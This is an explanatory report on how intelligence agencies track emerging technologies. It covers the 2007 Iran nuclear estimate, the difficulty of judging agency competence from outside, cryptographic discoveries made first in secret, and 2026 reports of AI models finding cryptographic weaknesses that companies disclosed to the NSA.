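# How Well Intelligence Agencies and Governments Track Emerging Technologies

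## What does an intelligence agency do when it assesses a technology?

An intelligence agency is a government body that gathers information about other countries and possible threats, some of it secretly, and turns it into judgements for leaders. Agencies have long assessed technology because governments want to know what weapons, codes and machines others can build, how soon they will have them and what they mean to do with them. The answers help leaders decide whether to impose sanctions, start a weapons programme of their own, sign a treaty or go to war.

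Most public knowledge of this work concerns the United States and Britain, because those governments have declassified the most. Chinese and Russian agencies also assess technology, but outsiders know little about how well they do it.

### From a question to a written estimate

The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iran's nuclear programme is a well-documented example of the US process. By late 2006 Iran was still enriching uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, if enriched further, a bomb. Thomas Fingar recalled officials in Washington asking, "How long before Iran gets the bomb?" At the time he chaired the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint judgements for all the US agencies. *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013), written by a RAND Corporation researcher for the CIA's in-house study centre, follows the case from the first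 request to the public row that ended it.

The agencies' public guide, *How the IC Works*, divides intelligence work into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Planning begins with what policymakers need to know. In this case, the Council wanted to update an assessment that drew on information several years old. Members of Congress, worried that the Bush administration was preparing for war, then used the annual defence act to require a comprehensive estimate. The deadline was early 2007 (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). The Council split the job into three estimates to make it manageable.

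An estimate is a formal written judgement by one or more agencies about something uncertain, often the future. The highest US form is the National Intelligence Estimate. In *Estimative Intelligence* (1993), Harold Ford, a former acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council, describes it as pooling all the evidence the agencies hold, from the most secret to the most public. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a participant who says that estimates are considered judgements about the likely course of events and should not be treated as predictions. Estimates also cover only foreign developments, so a president may learn from one how far another country has got with a technology, but someone else has to work out whether that country is ahead of the United States.

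Agencies collect information by recruiting human sources, intercepting signals, photographing sites from above and reading public material. Specialists then decode, translate and sort it. To produce an estimate, one or two senior specialists called national intelligence officers draw up terms of reference, which set the questions it will answer. A drafter, often on loan from the CIA, writes the text. Each agency reviews the draft separately, and then agency representatives meet to go through it line by line. The Iran estimate took several rounds of these meetings, each lasting several days. Agencies that disagree can put their dissent in the text, and the agency heads give final approval.

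By June 2007 the Iran draft was nearly at that last stage, and it essentially repeated a 2005 judgement that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Then new secret intelligence came in, and the Council stopped while its analysts checked the new material and reworked the old. The version the agencies approved in November opened by judging "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. The agencies estimated that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb sometime between 2010 and 2015, though the State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013.

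In intelligence estimates, likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind the judgement is. An agency can therefore have high confidence that something has only an even chance of happening. The Council had begun including a box in all its estimates to explain these terms, one of several reforms that followed its failure over Iraq in 2002.

Dissemination usually means delivering the estimate to the president, senior officials and Congress. In this case the government also published the main judgements, in December 2007. Evaluation is supposed to happen throughout the process. A formal text makes it possible because, as Ford points out, later officers can go back and see how well the estimate served.

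### Three ways of learning about a technology

The Iran case also contains each of the main ways in which a state finds out what someone else is building.

Secret collection covers spies, intercepted messages, and government satellites and sensors. It produced the reversal of 2007. Fingar recalled that a years-long effort had begun to yield significant new material, but that at first the Council did not know exactly what it had because nobody had cross-checked it. Such doubt is normal with secret sources, who may lie, exaggerate or misunderstand. After Iraq, the Council began requiring agencies to formally review the sources they had supplied for an estimate.

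Open sources are information that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as scientific papers, company filings, news reports and commercial satellite images. Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Natanz became public this way. In August 2002 a dissident group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that the plant existed, as did a heavy-water plant at Arak. In March 2003 the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, published an analysis of commercial satellite images that identified two large underground halls for enriching uranium. Such images have since become much sharper. *I Spy a Problem* (Zegart, 2023) reports that some now show manhole covers.

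Direct access means that the builder lets the government in or has a duty to report to it, through inspection, testing or disclosure rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had this kind of access in Iran. Access can give very firm facts, but only about what the inspectors know to ask for. In 1992 Iran let them visit every site they chose, and they saw nothing at odds with peaceful use. Iran's agreement with the IAEA at the time obliged it to declare a new plant only six months before nuclear material went in, so it could put up the buildings at Natanz without telling anyone. The inspectors also found it much harder to establish the purpose of nuclear material than to count it. In November 2003, with much better access, the IAEA listed repeated failures to report nuclear material but found "no evidence" tying them to a weapons programme. If the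 later American judgement is right, Iran had been running one until about that autumn.

Direct access is also the natural way to assess a technology when a country's own companies build it. British and American officials test some AI models this way before release.

### The main bodies and the budget

A handful of organisations come up repeatedly in the record.

- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the eighteen US bodies that together make up the intelligence community. Jay Clayton has held the post since August 2026.
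- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects intelligence abroad, above all from human sources, and has a large staff of analysts.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and makes and breaks codes.
- The National Intelligence Council, part of the Director's office, produces the National Intelligence Estimates.
- The Joint Intelligence Committee, in Britain's Cabinet Office, agrees the assessments that go to British ministers.
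- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a civilian body in Britain's science and technology ministry that tests advanced AI models.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, does similar work in the United States.

Intelligence and technology policy now overlap more in Washington. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Clayton also chairs a White House "Super Intelligence Force," where he works with several departments on cybersecurity and emerging technologies.

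The National Intelligence Council is weaker than it was in 2007. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* reports that the Director's office had about 2,000 staff at the start of President Trump's second term and little more than half that by July 2026. About 20 people had left the Council or lost their posts there, among them the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. In The Straits Times' *'Little lily pads'*, officials told Reuters that the CIA stopped co-authoring the Council's assessments in 2025, and that none of those assessments had focused on the current war in Iran. The CIA replied that it "participates fully", and the Director's office said that output remains close to its historic trend. Even on the official account the Council has lost people, so the careful procedure of 2007 shows how the system should work but may overstate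 how well it works now.

US intelligence funding rose about 8% in fiscal 2026, to $109.0 billion. Of that, Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program, ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* reported. That programme pays for the CIA, the NSA and the other agencies that serve national policymakers. The other $30.9 billion went to the Military Intelligence Program, which supports operations by the armed forces. The Department of War released that figure on 30 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The agencies have asked for roughly $132 billion for fiscal 2027.

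Outsiders can't tell from these totals how much the government spends on tracking foreign AI, biology or any other field, because it publishes no breakdown by agency or subject. Zegart notes that the totals also leave out some intelligence work in other departments, as well as military programmes whose main purpose isn't intelligence, such as the Reaper drone.

### Capability and intention

Much of the trouble over the Iran estimate came from the difference between capability, what a country or company can build, and intention, what it has decided to build. In a footnote, the Council defined the halted "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, and excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian, which was still going on. On this reading, Iran's leaders had put the decision to build a bomb on hold while their ability to build one kept growing.

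Capability is usually easier to judge than intentions, because it leaves things to count and photograph. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2007) stated that a ten-year horizon suits estimates of capability better than estimates of intentions. Intentions exist in a few people's heads, and those people change their minds and may be reacting to the government that is watching them. The agencies concluded that Iran had halted its weapons work mainly because of international pressure, so anyone forecasting Iran's programme also had to forecast Western policy. Ford adds that analysts often do not know about their own government's most sensitive moves.

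Assessing capability alone can mislead badly. On 19 June 1950, six days before North Korea invaded the South, the CIA judged in a memorandum that North Korean forces were strong enough to take Seoul. Some junior analysts wanted to include a serious warning of possible invasion, but the CIA overruled them and left out the question of intentions.

A miss occurs when an agency fails to see a real development or underestimates its speed or size. A false alarm is a report or prediction of a development that does not exist or never happens. The best-known false alarm is the October 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which became a central argument in the debate over going to war. Allied forces found no such weapons, and a presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements on the subject.

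An agency that raises the alarm on weaker evidence will have fewer misses but more false alarms, so counting only one kind of error is a poor way to judge its competence. Methods for scoring forecasts have to account for both.

### Why a new technology is harder

The Iran question was difficult, but it was about a weapon that other countries had been building since 1945. Analysts knew which materials it needed and what its signatures were, meaning the physical or public traces of a programme, such as an enrichment plant or a test site. The private group that studied Natanz could recognise enrichment halls from above because such plants already existed elsewhere. Analysts assessing a really new technology have no such comparison. During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimating how long Germany would need to build an atomic bomb had no finished programme to compare it with, because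 even the Allies' own was incomplete.

An agency's task also depends on who develops the technology. Zegart observes that the US government itself developed the internet and the satellite navigation system GPS, and that it kept nuclear technology secret from the start. She writes that nearly all of today's emerging technologies come from outside government, and that the work involves foreign investors, multinational staff and customers around the world. This helps agencies because more of the evidence is public, but the people who know most work for companies that may have no duty to explain their work to the government. Agencies also have to follow thousands of private projects, where they once followed a few state laboratories.

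The builders themselves may not know what will work. In 1949, a spy could have copied every paper on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and come away with a design that its inventors later gave up. The workable idea came in 1951, and no stolen document could have revealed that date in advance because nobody had found the answer yet. In such a case, the best an honest agency can do is give a wide range of dates and say what would narrow it.

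### What counts as knowing enough

Ford wrote that many estimates of his time were accurate and influential, but that some were wrong, some were too vague to be useful, and some were accurate but ignored. The agencies' own guide lists timeliness among the things they check. Together these give a workable standard, under which a government has learned what it needs to know about a technology if its judgement is right, comes early enough to affect a decision, and reaches the people who decide in a form they understand. How much warning is enough depends on the response. A year's warning of a new weapon is enough time to make a diplomatic protest, but not to build a defence that takes five years.

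The Iran estimate does well on the first test and less well on the others. Senior intelligence officials were repeating its main findings in early 2012, and Treverton says newer information tended to confirm them. But the agencies reported the halt four years after they believed it had happened, and most of a year after the date Congress had set. The judgement reached the president, who called its opening words "eye-popping". In the uproar that followed, the footnote about civilian enrichment was overlooked, although American sanctions policy was trying to stop that enrichment. Treverton thinks policymakers wanted to know how worried to be about Iran's nuclear activities as a whole, and the Council led with the answer to a narrower question.

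## Why is it hard to judge an intelligence agency from outside?

The Iran estimate is unusually easy to assess because the government published its main judgements and officials later explained how they had reached them. Outsiders can see much less of most intelligence work, and what they do see is unrepresentative.

### Failures come out and successes stay in

After a surprise attack, legislators hold hearings, journalists look for warnings that were ignored, and a commission publishes a report. A correct judgement usually produces none of this. Riehle (2025), who draws on a career as a US counterintelligence analyst in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, gives the example of Libya's agreement to end its weapons of mass destruction programme. The public saw a victory for diplomacy, but six months of intensive intelligence work had come first. Politicians have little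 reason to correct this impression. Fingar, who ran the Council that wrote the Iran estimate, claimed that Washington recognises "only two possibilities: policy success and intelligence failure."

The researcher Alex Bollfrass writes in Good Authority that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose failures "rather than the baseline of competence". He spent several years in government archives comparing estimates of foreign nuclear programmes, and found that the American and British record was much better than the famous cases suggest.

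Outsiders can't calculate an intelligence agency's failure rate because they don't know how many attempts it has made or how many failed. Jervis (2010), a political scientist who consulted for the CIA, makes this point in *Why Intelligence Fails*, though he is sure that failures are not rare. He adds that studying only failures makes explanations of them unreliable. Suppose a commission finds that the analysts who missed an attack had relied on an untested assumption. Analysts who got other questions right may have done the same, and unless somebody checks, the commission can't know whether the assumption caused the miss.

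People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Critics often list the Soviet collapse among the CIA's worst failures. CIA analysts reply that they had described the weakening economy, growing unrest and the forces pulling the republics apart, and that nobody could have predicted the day Mikhail Gorbachev would announce the end.

### A warning that works can look like a mistake

An accurate warning can look like a false alarm. If an agency warns of an attack and the government mobilises, the enemy may call the attack off. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Betts, takes this paradox from the scholar Avi Shlaim, who saw that such a success would discredit the analysts responsible for it. General Martin Herem reportedly put it more bluntly, telling his intelligence chief that "failure is written into your job description" after taking command of Estonia's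 defence forces in 2018.

A false alarm can lead to a missed attack later by damaging the credibility of whoever raised it. In May 1973 Israel's commanders thought an Arab attack more likely than they did that October. None came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that he could no longer argue effectively with his intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. Betts reports this second-hand, from another scholar. An outsider looking back at May 1973 cannot easily tell whether Israel deterred an attack or nobody was about to launch one.

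Technology forecasts can also look wrong because they prompted action that prevented what they predicted. US agencies believed that international pressure led Iran to halt its nuclear weapons work. If they were right, earlier warnings about the programme probably helped to create that pressure, yet anyone who later checked a forecast of an early Iranian bomb against events would have counted it as wrong.

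### Budgets show effort

An intelligence agency's results are hard to see from outside, and its budget may not show how well it performs either. US intelligence spending fell by about a fifth in the 1990s and then, by Zegart's figures, rose 49% in real terms between 2001 and 2022. She thinks the agencies adapted badly in both periods, first to terrorism and then to new technology, and concludes that money matters less than people assume.

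Her main evidence is the failure to stop the attacks of September 2001. She counted twenty-three occasions when the CIA or the FBI might have penetrated the plot. In one of them, fifty to sixty CIA officials had access to information about two al-Qaeda members with links to the United States, but for a year and a half nobody put either man on the State Department's watchlist. The CIA had never been in the habit of listing such people, and a bigger budget would probably not have changed that. Her study has the weakness Jervis describes, because it starts from a disaster, and she believes the extra money after 2001 did improve counter-terrorism. But outsiders can learn little about what an agency knows from its spending alone.

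Even official auditors can be denied access. In 1996 the General Accounting Office was checking for Congress whether the CIA had carried out reforms meant to make its work more useful to policymakers. It reported that the CIA's director had refused to supply the documents. The CIA held that only certain congressional committees could oversee it.

### The argument for hidden competence

Former employees are another obvious source, but two nearly identical online essays from 2023 start with reasons to distrust them. *Assessment of intelligence agency functionality is difficult yet important* appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, and *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous* appeared on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good.

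The writer argues that an agency's weak parts are easier to see than its strong ones. Corruption, factional fights and boredom drive people out, so the worst units lose the most staff, and those who leave do much of the talking. Units with good managers, interesting work and valuable secrets keep their staff, who stay quiet. Outsiders also meet junior and middle-ranking officials far more often than senior ones, and assume the senior ones are similar. They conclude that the whole agency is incompetent and harmless. The writer thinks a mixture is more likely, with some useless parts and some very capable ones that have much more influence over governments.

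Agencies are even harder to judge because deception is part of their work. The essays suggest that posing as an incompetent bureaucrat is excellent camouflage. They also say that secrets are hard to buy because staff assume anyone offering money is testing their loyalty for their own agency. A foreign service that does find a seller has to worry that it is paying a double agent for false information.

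The claim about turnover is plausible, but the essays give no figures for it, and there is some evidence against it. US intelligence lost about a quarter of its workforce in the 1990s, and Zegart notes that this happened through voluntary departures, with no attempt to keep the best people. People with good outside offers are often the first to leave this way, so some of those who left probably came from strong units.

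One commenter on *Assessment of intelligence agency functionality is difficult yet important* agreed that governments contain many of the world's most and least competent people, but thought that leaders' attention was the scarce resource. American presidents cared intensely about spy satellites, and the satellites became extremely good. Work on subjects that leaders ignore continues by routine. If that is right, an agency's best work is a poor guide to how well it follows a technology that no leader has asked about.

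Others thought the argument was close to unfalsifiable, and its treatment of lie detectors shows why. Both essays call it "unambiguously a mistake" to dismiss the technology as hopelessly inaccurate, but then describe the matter as more of a toss-up. A commenter under *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous* looked up the paper cited in support, whose abstract advises courts to keep excluding brain-scan lie-detection evidence until the method meets scientific standards. In an earlier exchange, the writer had said that people who think lie detection doesn't work are not to be trusted, even honest experts, because they are likely targets of disinformation. By that reasoning, no study could refute the claim.

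The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan are better evidence against the idea that intelligence agencies are secretly very competent. A commenter on an earlier version of the argument said that both wars were top American priorities and that both went horribly. Writing from memory, the commenter said that senior officers in Afghanistan accepted inflated reports about the Afghan army, so predictions about what would follow the American withdrawal were wrong. Presidents and generals also share responsibility for a lost war. Still, the writer conceded that the wars count against the existence of a highly competent core, but suggested that such a core would use its best people sparingly to avoid exposing them to foreign spies. That may be true, but any failure could be explained the same way.

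### How much one failure proves

Bayes's rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an observer between two hypotheses. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose an agency answers yes-or-no questions and is either uniformly incompetent or mixed. If it is uniformly incompetent, every unit is right 50% of the time. If it is mixed, strong units answer two-thirds of the questions and are right 95% of the time, while weak units answer the rest and are right 50% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 80%. An outside observer initially thinks the two cases are equally likely. The agency answers twenty questions in a decade, and every mistake becomes public.

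The observer now reads about a failure. Over twenty questions, a uniformly incompetent agency is practically certain to make at least one mistake (the probability is 1 − 0.5²⁰), but a mixed agency also has a 98.8% chance of making one (1 − 0.8²⁰). The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so the observer's confidence that the agency is mixed should drop only from 50% to 49.7%.

The same two hypotheses come apart quickly when the observer finds the evidence in some other way than waiting for bad news.

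| What the observer learns | Probability if uniformly incompetent | Probability if mixed | Confidence in "mixed" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 20 answers was wrong | over 99.9% | 98.8% | 49.7% |
| One question, chosen in advance, went wrong | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| 8 of 10 answers, drawn at random, were right | 4.4% | 30.2% | 87% |
| 5 of 10 answers, drawn at random, were right | 24.6% | 2.6% | 10% |

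The wars resemble the second row more than the first, because the commenter had a reason to look at them besides the outcome: they were top priorities. If a mixed agency gives its top priorities to its strong units, the probability that it fails on one drops to 5%, and a failure lowers confidence in "mixed" further, to 9%. Under the defence about hidden reserves, failure is as likely in a mixed agency as in an incompetent one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a failure does not lower confidence in "mixed". But a success in such a case would not raise it either.

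Even a fair sample of an agency's judgments needs a baseline, because the odds of guessing right are not always even. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming and was "only wrong twice". That is a success rate of about 96%, but his forecasts would have been useless to any government.

### Are failures inevitable?

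In a 1978 article, Betts gave another reason not to read too much into one failure. He argued that no reorganisation can prevent failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, analysts are torn between interpretations, and the reforms that follow a disaster fade. Fixing one kind of mistake also often encourages another. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, US decision makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. In October 1973, officials had made the opposite mistake, dismissing warning signs because finished analysis had played down the chance of war.

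Betts was equally sceptical about new structures. Proposals for reforming Israeli intelligence after the 1973 war included a special adviser to the prime minister, more independence for civilian intelligence and a central evaluation unit. He listed an American equivalent for each, but the Americans had also failed to foresee the war.

He thought the worst failures came mainly from leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He still thought so nearly thirty years later. A CIA review of his 2007 book *Enemies of Intelligence* quotes his judgement that failures occur "more often at the consuming than the producing end", and reports that he expected better analytic procedures to bring only marginal gains.

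This argument is easy to abuse. Even if some failures are inevitable, an agency that is wrong once in twenty attempts is very different from one that is wrong half the time. Blaming leaders doesn't fit every case either, because the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was itself wrong.

Jervis also thinks that failures will keep happening, and he sees no reason to believe they have become less frequent. Intelligence is a contest between hiders and finders, and the hiders usually have the easier job. But he distinguishes estimates that don't match later events from work that falls short of what good analysts could have done with the information they had. After studying the 1979 Iranian revolution and Iraq's weapons, he concluded that analysts had made significant errors in both cases, but that correcting them would have made the judgements less certain without reversing them. When evidence is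 thin, the most reasonable conclusion can be false. Whether an estimate turned out to be right is therefore weaker evidence of the analysts' skill than it seems.

### What outsiders can use

Declassified estimates are the most direct evidence, because a reader can compare what an agency wrote with what happened. But they are released late. Jervis's study of the CIA's performance on Iran in 1979 stayed secret for about thirty years. The sample is also skewed, because the officials who ran the CIA's programme for releasing old records chose to start with material that was easy to declassify. The archives also hold fewer records of the worst misses, because an agency that never thought of a danger wrote no estimate of it.

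Post-mortems are more valuable for the documents they release than for their verdicts. In *Why postmortems fail*, Jervis (2022) argues that political pressure and psychological bias usually lead to flawed methods and often to misleading results. Popular explanations can also be wrong for decades. Many people believe that the CIA missed the Iranian revolution because it depended on the Shah's secret police for information, but Jervis found that the evidence does not support this. The official inquiries into Iraq, however, released so much material that he could publish his own analysis within a few years.

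Leaks are among the few sources that show what an agency does well. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the NSA shocked security specialists, who had speculated about individual operations but had not imagined that so many of them were real. A leak can also reveal a secret discovery, for instance in cryptography. But the leaker chooses what to take, and an agency's skill at collecting messages doesn't prove that its analysts drew the right conclusions from them.

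Scored forecasts can avoid the selection problem if someone scores every judgement from a given period, including the unremarkable correct ones. Agencies have found this hard. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed thirty-six of its assessments of communist intentions. It classed twenty-five as correct, eight as "not yet proved incorrect" and three, all about China, as wrong. The reviewers admitted that the committee had missed the Berlin blockade and the North Korean invasion, and that some of its drafting had been vague enough to leave a wide margin for error.

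The CIA began similar studies in the 1950s. Sherman Kent, who ran its estimates board, called reviewing important past estimates "a major pain in the neck", according to Marchio's *How good is your batting average?*. The CIA's Abbot Smith wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) that he had tried to work out the share of correct judgements and found it impossible.

US reviewers now routinely grade a random sample of reports on sourcing, logic, clarity and other standards. They don't grade accuracy, one of the nine official standards, because it is so hard to determine. Riehle found an exception in a declassified 2016 review, which rated 87% of the intelligence community's judgements about the future as accurate, compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. The reviewers also classed 45% of all the judgements as unclear, so neither figure is reliable.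 But a gap that large between one office and the whole community is easier to explain if some agencies are better than others than if all are incompetent.

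## Do secret agencies know more than open science?

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is the best field for testing whether agencies are secretly very competent. Government mathematicians and public researchers have worked on the same problems for decades, and some of the secret work has since become public, along with its dates. Outsiders can therefore measure how far ahead the agencies were, at least in the cases they have admitted.

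### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, researchers who published on codes assumed that two people who wanted to write in secret must first share a key, the information that scrambles and unscrambles a message. Armies and embassies sent keys by courier, which was slow and expensive and left the keys open to theft.

Public-key cryptography, which secure websites depend on, lets two strangers communicate safely over a tapped line without first sharing a secret. Each person has a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it.

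James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. He had read a wartime report on a telephone scheme in which the listener added noise to the line and then subtracted it, which nobody else could do without knowing what the noise was. Ellis realised that the recipient of a message could take part in scrambling it. He lacked a practical calculation that was easy to do and very hard to undo.

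Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had joined GCHQ a few months earlier, supplied one in November 1973. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11. The recipient publishes their product, 33, and a power, 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a private power, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The private power works because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20, and an eavesdropper can't calculate 20 without first splitting 33 into its primes. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. (Cocks used the product itself as the public power, a special case of the same method.)

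A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, wrote up a different method in January 1974 and a more efficient version of it in August 1976. By then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford had come up with the same idea, and published it that November. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found the general form of Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ did not make its work public until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

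The secret lasted twenty-seven years, but GCHQ's lead over open research was only about six years for the idea and under four for the first practical method. GCHQ also got little from the discovery at first, because the calculations were too heavy for the computers of the time. Diffie and Hellman, who had no agency's existing systems to think about, saw that the holder of a private key can also sign a document in a way that anyone can check. This use, the digital signature, does not appear in the papers GCHQ released, and it became about as important as secrecy.

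### The unexplained tables in DES

The NSA's longest confirmed lead concerned a way of attacking ciphers. In the mid-1970s the US government adopted an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which banks and other businesses used for decades. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds, each time passing pieces of it through eight small substitution tables. The NSA had advised on the design, and neither IBM nor the government would explain how the designers had chosen the tables. Many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness that only the NSA could exploit.

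In 1990 two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a technique for breaking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the cipher to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in the same chosen way, and compares the results. If the cipher is weak, some differences between the results turn up more often than they would by chance, and since the pattern depends on the key, the attacker can use it to recover the key piece by piece.

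DES resisted the new attack surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir eventually found a way to break all sixteen rounds, but it needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, roughly 140 trillion, which is far too many to be practical. When they changed the cipher's unexplained tables, it usually became much weaker.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the original IBM team, explained why in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994. The team had known about the technique by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. One of their design rules countered it directly. For any chosen difference between two inputs to a table, 32 pairs of inputs have that difference, and the rule allowed no more than eight of those pairs to produce the same output difference. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers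 and taken away an advantage the United States had over other countries.

That is a lead of about sixteen years, but the NSA was never alone in holding it. The journalist Steven Levy reports in *Crypto* (2001) that IBM's researchers found the method themselves, and that the NSA, which already knew it, asked them to keep quiet. A capable company team had caught up with the agency after only a short time on the problem. Because the method stayed secret, other designers went on producing ciphers that it could break, such as FEAL, which Japan's telephone company NTT introduced in 1987.

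Outsiders were wrong about the DES tables, but they were right that the key was too short. Diffie and Hellman argued in 1977 that a rich attacker could try every 56-bit key, and estimated that a machine to do it in about a day would cost $20 million. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a key-search machine for under $250,000 and found a key in less than three days.

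### Did the lead shrink?

Open researchers sometimes seem to find methods that secret agencies have missed. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, which could break the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) with fewer messages than differential cryptanalysis needed. The substitution tables in DES were not especially strong against the new method, so the designers probably had not known of it, though an agency that did know might have left the weakness in on purpose.

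The NSA also designed SHA, a standard that condenses a file into a short fingerprint so that anyone can detect tampering. In 1995, two years after the standard's release, the agency made one small change and said only that it corrected a flaw. In 1998, the French researchers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that worked on the old version but not the new one. As with DES, academics caught up with the agency, but this time it took them three years.

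| Discovery | Known in secret | Published openly | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| The method now called RSA | 1973 | 1977 | under 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years |
| Flaw in the first SHA | by 1995 | 1998 | about 3 years |

Recent leads would look shorter in this table even if the typical lead were as long as ever, because outsiders can measure a lead only after it has ended. An agency has little reason to reveal a method that nobody else has found. A lead that began in 1974 could have lasted 50 years and still appear, but one that began in 2016 can appear only if it lasted ten years or less.

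The agencies' own choices are better evidence. In 1997 the US government opened a public competition to replace DES. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed the winning cipher, now called AES, and the NSA approved it for top secret American documents in 2003. The agency would hardly have done so if its mathematicians had known a practical way to break the cipher or had thought public researchers incapable of judging one. Snowden's leaked documents also showed the NSA putting great effort into getting around encryption by stealing keys, weakening products and influencing standards. It would have had less need to do this if it could break the strongest ciphers directly, although the files he took may not have included its most closely guarded mathematics.

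Government teams had kept up in at least some areas. In 2012 security researchers found Flame, a piece of spying software that the *Washington Post* attributed to the United States and Israel. It used a forged digital certificate to pass as a genuine Microsoft update. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer and a leading expert on such forgeries, found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of a known attack. Academics had demonstrated a similar forgery in 2008, so the two groups seem to have been at about the same level.

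### December 2026

Companies then began using AI to find weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found using one of its models. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of AES. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical quantum attack on another family of codes. According to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*, the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, and 21 outside cryptographers had worked with the company to review such advances.

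Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the AI testers at CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these conversations went on in secret for months, and that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics chosen to resist quantum computers. It called the companies' discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

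*The New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose story Khaleej Times published as *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarizes a German report, describes a narrower request that allowed small teams to continue if they coordinated closely with the NSA. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied.

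On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They announced no pause, and AFP took the statement as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

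The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, who had responded a day earlier to the case for slowing down. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomed coordination with security agencies and care over what to disclose, but opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that people trust codes because they have survived attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field's growth. Still, the record supports her second point, since within a few years researchers at Stanford and MIT found what GCHQ was hiding, without any leak.

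The NSA learned from the companies, not from its own work, that their models could find such weaknesses and how quickly the models were improving. Its request for a pause does not show whether it already knew of the weaknesses themselves. It could have made the same request whether the discovery surprised it or it was already keeping the weaknesses secret. In the 1970s, it asked IBM to keep quiet about a technique the NSA already knew.

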